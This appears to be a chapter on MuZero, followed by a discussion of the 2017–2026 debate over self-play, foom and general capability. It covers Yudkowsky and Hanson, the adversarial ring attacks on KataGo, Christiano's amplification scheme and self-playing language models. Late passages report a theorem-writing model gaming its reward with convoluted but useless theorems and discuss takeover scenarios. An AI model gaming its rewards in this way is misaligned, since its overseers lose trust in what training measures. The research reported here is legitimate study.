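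where k runs from 0, the encoded position, to 5. Each L measures a prediction error. The new term compares the predicted reward, r, with the actual reward, u. MuZero keeps the other terms from AlphaGo Zero's loss, but adds up the value and policy errors over all the steps.

In board games, z is the final result, and the team leaves out the reward term because nothing is scored before the end. Atari games can last half an hour and give points throughout, so MuZero adds up the next n rewards and then uses the search's own estimate, V, for everything after that:

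zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿVₜ₊ₙ

The discount, γ, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the next two rewards are 1 and 0, and the search estimates a value of 5 for the position after them. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. For Atari, DeepMind used ten rewards and a discount of 0.997.

The loss doesn't compare the hidden state with the real board or screen, so the hidden state doesn't have to contain enough to reproduce either. Training adjusts all three functions together, and an error at the fifth step propagates back through every use of g that led to it, and then through h. The hidden state therefore tends to keep whatever helps predict rewards, values and policies, and can lose the rest. DeepMind's analogy is that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

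An earlier DeepMind system, the predictron, also learned an abstract model solely to predict value, but it didn't choose actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues identify value prediction networks, published in 2017, as perhaps the closest predecessor to MuZero. They planned with actions but had no learned policy to guide the search.

### What MuZero still gets from the rules

DeepMind announced MuZero as mastering games "without rules", which is true of the search below the root. AlphaZero's search used the rules for three things, and MuZero replaced each of them with learned predictions:

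- Finding the next position. MuZero uses g to predict the next hidden state.
- Ruling out illegal moves. Inside the tree, MuZero allows every move, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.
- Recognising the end of a game. MuZero's search can continue past the end, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result from there.

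MuZero still receives a list of the legal moves at the root of its search tree. It also learns from real games, in which ordinary software applies the rules, produces each new position and reports the winner. A person could learn chess in a similar way by playing on a computer that rejects illegal moves.

The designers' knowledge of each game also shaped the inputs. For chess, they extended the history from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, because one rule allows a draw after 50 moves by each player without a capture or pawn move.

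### Results in board games and Atari

For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training, all of a newer generation than AlphaZero's. With both programs running 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. MuZero used 16 residual blocks per evaluation, compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden state may carry forward analysis from earlier in the tree, so that each further step deepens the analysis of the position.

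In Go, MuZero's learned model held up in long searches, where small errors might be expected to build up. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but it kept pace with AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator, when both had up to 10 seconds. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report in *MuZero* a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points as search time rose from 0.1 to 50 seconds per move.

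The Atari tests covered 57 games. DeepMind scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and the human testers' score was 100%, which allows comparisons between games with very different point systems. R2D2 and LASER, the strongest earlier programs in the comparison, were both model-free.

| Program | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
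| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not reported |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

At 60 frames per second, 20 billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play for each game. MuZero Reanalyze, designed to learn from less experience, trained on about 39 days of play per game. It uses the latest network to search positions from old games again, which gives it better training targets without playing more.

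Despite its high average scores, MuZero failed completely in some games. It beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games but scored below the human testers in six. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do a lot before earning any points, it scored zero, while the human testers averaged about 4,750.

Longer searches also helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off. The trained program played well with just one simulation. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that search helped less because the learned model is less accurate in Atari.

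Search mattered more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, versions of MuZero trained with more simulations per move learned faster and finished with higher scores, though six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn a good policy. The team also replaced MuZero's training method with R2D2's model-free one, keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score, so in this game, at least, MuZero's advantage came from its training method.

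### Limits and successors

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic. It predicts exactly one next state for each action, so it cannot directly represent a dice roll, which has several possible outcomes. This limitation mattered little in the tests, because the board games involve no chance and the Atari simulator is deterministic. The method also does not directly handle games of hidden information, such as poker, where a player must reason about cards that only the opponent can see.

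Later versions dealt with some of these limits. Stochastic MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2022, added chance events to the model and could play backgammon. EfficientZero, from 2021, reached a median of 109% of human performance on a smaller set of Atari games after only two hours of play per game. In 2022, DeepMind and YouTube also applied a version of MuZero to video compression and reduced the data needed by an average of 4% without lowering quality.

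## The debate over self-play and general capability, 2017–2026

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In 2008 they had debated "foom", a scenario in which one AI system's abilities grow so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious possibility. Hanson expected many companies to improve AI together, sharing components and knowledge, so that no single system would get far ahead.

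### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought an AI would need the many particular things people have learned about each field, and that this need would be a barrier to sudden gains. AlphaGo Zero did without the knowledge Go players had built up over centuries and became stronger than the versions that had used it.

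Hanson's view also implied that one lab was unlikely to pull far ahead, since adapting AI to a new field would take parts developed by many companies. DeepMind had needed few parts and had no close rival. Progress had also been very fast. Two years earlier, no program was known to have beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. In 2008, Yudkowsky had based most of his case on AI systems that redesign themselves. AlphaGo Zero didn't do this, and he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

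Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system. But he expected sceptics to fall back on the claim that the real world is full of facts an AI can't absorb quickly, and he wanted them to write that assumption down so that later evidence could test it.

Hanson replied that DeepMind had found one more simple, general tool. Computers have long sorted lists at a superhuman level, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions with little more than matrix arithmetic, yet neither tool brought broad competence much closer. Programmers solve most problems by combining many simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. If building general AI works the same way, no single discovery will let one team overtake the world economy. Hanson conceded that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

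The underlying disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson was about whether a few simple tools could ever be enough for general capability. One reader suggested that a long series of AI systems that grew more capable without growing more complex would support Yudkowsky's view. Hanson agreed that this was the relevant kind of evidence, but AlphaGo Zero was only one example.

### What Go supplies, and how quickly others caught up

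Go is about as favourable a setting for self-play as one could design. The rules are exact, so the program can generate games without interacting with the outside world. Simulating a game takes little computation, which largely explains why training was so fast. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, and a person playing one game a day would need more than 13,000 years to match that. Every game has a clear winner. The program always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games and the results remain informative.

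A company developing a drug runs experiments that take months and may give ambiguous results, and it has no equally matched opponent to set it problems of the right difficulty. Yudkowsky's argument about human knowledge therefore holds for Go and similar games, but it applies to other fields only to the extent that they offer substitutes for quick, clear results and an equally matched opponent.

The claim about DeepMind's lead was easier to test. Yudkowsky had suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or expertise that other groups lacked. On 25 October 2017, six days after the *Nature* paper appeared, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program that copied DeepMind's design almost exactly. It began with a tiny network, and volunteers supplied the computing power, typically from more than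 500 connected machines. In early 2018 another group adapted the code to chess, and observers expected volunteers to need a year to match about twelve hours of AlphaZero's training.

So the expertise spread within a week. Hardware was the real obstacle, but only temporarily. KataGo, the open-source program discussed earlier, beat both Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo after only 513 GPU-days of training. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero never played outside programs, so nobody knows exactly when they overtook it. But DeepMind had published its method. A lab that kept such a method secret might hold its lead for longer, though there is no way to tell from the Go programs how much longer.

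### Marcus on what the programmers built in

Gary Marcus disputed a different claim, that these programs had started as blank slates. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats a system's abilities as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have little more than experience and a simple learning rule, but DeepMind's programmers had given AlphaGo Zero tree search, convolutional layers, the structure of the board and the rules.

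Marcus contrasted AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which had no game rules and no tree search. He assumed that the Atari program couldn't have mastered Go unaltered, and concluded that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the rules and the search. The assumption is plausible, but Marcus had no test to cite. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and not reported the failure.

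MuZero's search runs on a learned model, so the point about rules no longer applies, but the point about tree search still does because DeepMind's programmers supplied the search. Marcus had also predicted that a single system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than a program for either alone. MuZero fits this prediction fairly well, because it added the learned model to AlphaZero's search.

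Marcus's objection weakens the idea that learning alone produced the result more than it weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky had argued that a good general design matters more than accumulated knowledge of a field, and tree search is part of the design. The objection also limits how far anyone can generalise from the result, because a design that suits two-player games with no hidden information may not suit language or social reasoning.

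### The blind spot in KataGo

Self-play also left weaknesses that ordinary matches hadn't revealed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it started with random play and would have lost almost every game to the full-strength program, the team first matched it against early, weak versions, a progression that self-play provides automatically.

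The team's first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely. The team then trained a second attacker against the patched program, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

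The attacker loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it hadn't trained against either program.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games from ring positions. This soon stopped the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues retrained that attacker and beat the improved networks (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They also tried their own defence, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds.

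| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None, 2022 network | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Retrained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
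| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |

Training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. More search helps KataGo, but 10 million simulations can take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

For a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which relies less on small local patches. It also lost to ring attacks. It still reached professional strength, so a strong Go program can do without convolution. Marcus had doubted this, at least for comparable amounts of training. With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. If a program only faces opponents that play as it does, they may never exploit the mistakes they share with it.

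In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo shows that a program can be far stronger than any human and still fall far short of that. Its weakness also qualifies Yudkowsky's dismissal of human Go knowledge, because amateurs easily learn to handle these rings and KataGo hadn't learned to do so from millions of games. Nobody outside DeepMind could run the attack on AlphaGo Zero, but Wang and colleagues note that another team beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games when it used 800 simulations per move.

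### Amplification as a model for alignment

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, saw AlphaGo Zero's training loop as a possible way to build AI systems that do what people want. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he used "amplification" to mean the step in which the search improves on the network's choice of move, before the network is trained to match it.

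Other forms of amplification could replace MCTS. For example, a question-answering system could call itself many times, first to break a hard question into parts and then to answer each part. Training would teach it to give the combined answer directly, and the next round would start from this stronger system.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people care about, and nobody knows how to write one. Christiano's scheme needs an amplification step that makes a system more capable without changing what it is trying to do. He warns that MCTS wouldn't qualify if it pursued a simple goal in the real world, because it would reach that goal in ways people never wanted. Letting a system think for longer might qualify, if the system started out close enough to aligned.

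Readers raised two concerns. The training step could introduce bad behaviour even if amplification didn't, and one reader thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the plan. Another pointed out that a game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random, so the result always corrects the network to some degree. The general scheme lacks this correction because the system learns only to agree with its own longer deliberations. KataGo's mistakes with ring-shaped groups of stones suggest that this concern is serious, since its network and search kept sharing the same error even though every game had a clear winner.

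### Starting from human text

The general AI systems of the 2020s were trained differently from AlphaGo Zero. Language models learn first by predicting huge amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further with human examples and reinforcement learning. The human data gave these models their breadth. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, concede in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world.

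"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that the field gave up a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself when it turned to large language models trained on human data. It also argues that useful human data is running out and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from experience, with rewards based on measured consequences. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results.

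The essay proposes a research programme but reports no new experiments. Heart rates and exam results are slower and noisier signals than the result of a Go game, and a tutor could raise exam scores without teaching much. Silver and Sutton observe that physical experience takes time, which might slow an AI's self-improvement. Yudkowsky had expected sceptics to raise a similar obstacle. In 2026 Silver was pursuing the larger idea through Ineffable Intelligence, a company betting that reinforcement learning can reach superintelligence.

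Mathematics is a middle case, because a computer can check a formal proof as reliably as it can score a game. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that allows such checks. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof combines a network with a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, with two to three days of extra training on each. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

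AlphaProof started with far more human material than AlphaGo Zero. Its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. It also needed problems for reinforcement learning. Self-play in Go generates varied positions from an empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position. The team therefore used a language model to translate about a million human problems into about 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations did little harm, because they were still statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

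### Language models that set their own problems

Other researchers have tried to remove the human-written problems too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both write programming exercises and solve them, while ordinary software ran the programs to check the answers. The model's reward for writing an exercise is the fraction of its attempts to solve it that fail, or zero if they all fail. An exercise it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. The reward encourages exercises that are difficult but solvable for the model, much as an equally matched opponent in Go is challenging but beatable.

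Training on these exercises raised one model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the exercises were all about code. The "zero" in the title refers only to the exercises, since the model was a version of Qwen2.5 and had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. Larger starting models gained more, with average improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Self-play here seems to build on what the model had already learned from people.

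Self-play can also fail completely. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote. Its accuracy rose from about 14% to around 70% when a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the model was rewarded only for matching the program's true output. The model had begun writing programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn.

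Pu and colleagues then repeated the test in a tiny artificial language in which every program has exactly one answer. Without the filter, models rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting level instead of collapsing, while models rewarded for matching their own answers still got worse. The rules of Go likewise guarantee that every game is valid and has a definite result, so DeepMind never had to build such a filter.

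In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model wrote theorems for another copy to prove in Lean. The first copy gradually learned to earn its reward with long, convoluted theorems that were valid but taught the prover little. The team added a third copy to judge whether each theorem was clear and relevant to a set of 3,323 target problems. The prover then kept improving for longer, and a fitted curve put its eventual success rate 7% above that of reinforcement learning without self-play. But people had chosen the target problems, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by reading its mistakes in a trial run. The starting model had also already trained extensively on Lean proofs.

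### The 2017 predictions after nine years

Language models are the kind of evidence Hanson had agreed would matter. A single model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, and its abilities come mostly from one training method applied on a very large scale. Yudkowsky later said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity such systems needed. Hanson's expectation that broad competence would require a complicated assembly of tools has held up poorly.

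Human knowledge has mattered more than AlphaGo Zero suggested. Language models get their breadth from it, and AlphaProof and the self-play experiments all started with it. But acquiring it hasn't been much of a barrier, since models learn it from text in bulk, without specialists entering it field by field. In 2017, Yudkowsky had doubted that this would be hard for AI.

The evidence on leads is mixed. AlphaProof solved 56% of a set of university competition problems, compared with 5% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the next best system in the comparison. Much of the difference came from the computation spent on each problem, but AlphaProof still solved 28% with two minutes on one TPU. Hubert and colleagues say that training of this kind is probably beyond most academic groups. But Bailey and colleagues at Stanford built their system from a DeepSeek model, another group's collection of problems, Lean,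 and OpenAI models that prepared the data. This is close to the shared pool of components Hanson had described.

No AI system had overtaken the rest of the world by December 2026. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had never cited AlphaGo Zero as a reason to expect foom by a particular date. But because systems had improved so much through scale alone, he came to think it more plausible that the world would spend some time with roughly human-level AI before any foom began.

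Self-play hasn't produced runaway improvement either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of systems that help to train themselves, describes collapse as the default when either the filter on training data or the link between rewards and reality fails. Self-play alone is therefore unlikely to lead to runaway improvement in fields without a reliable way to check results. This is much weaker evidence about AI systems that speed up progress by doing AI research, since they can design experiments and build new checks instead of only practising against themselves.
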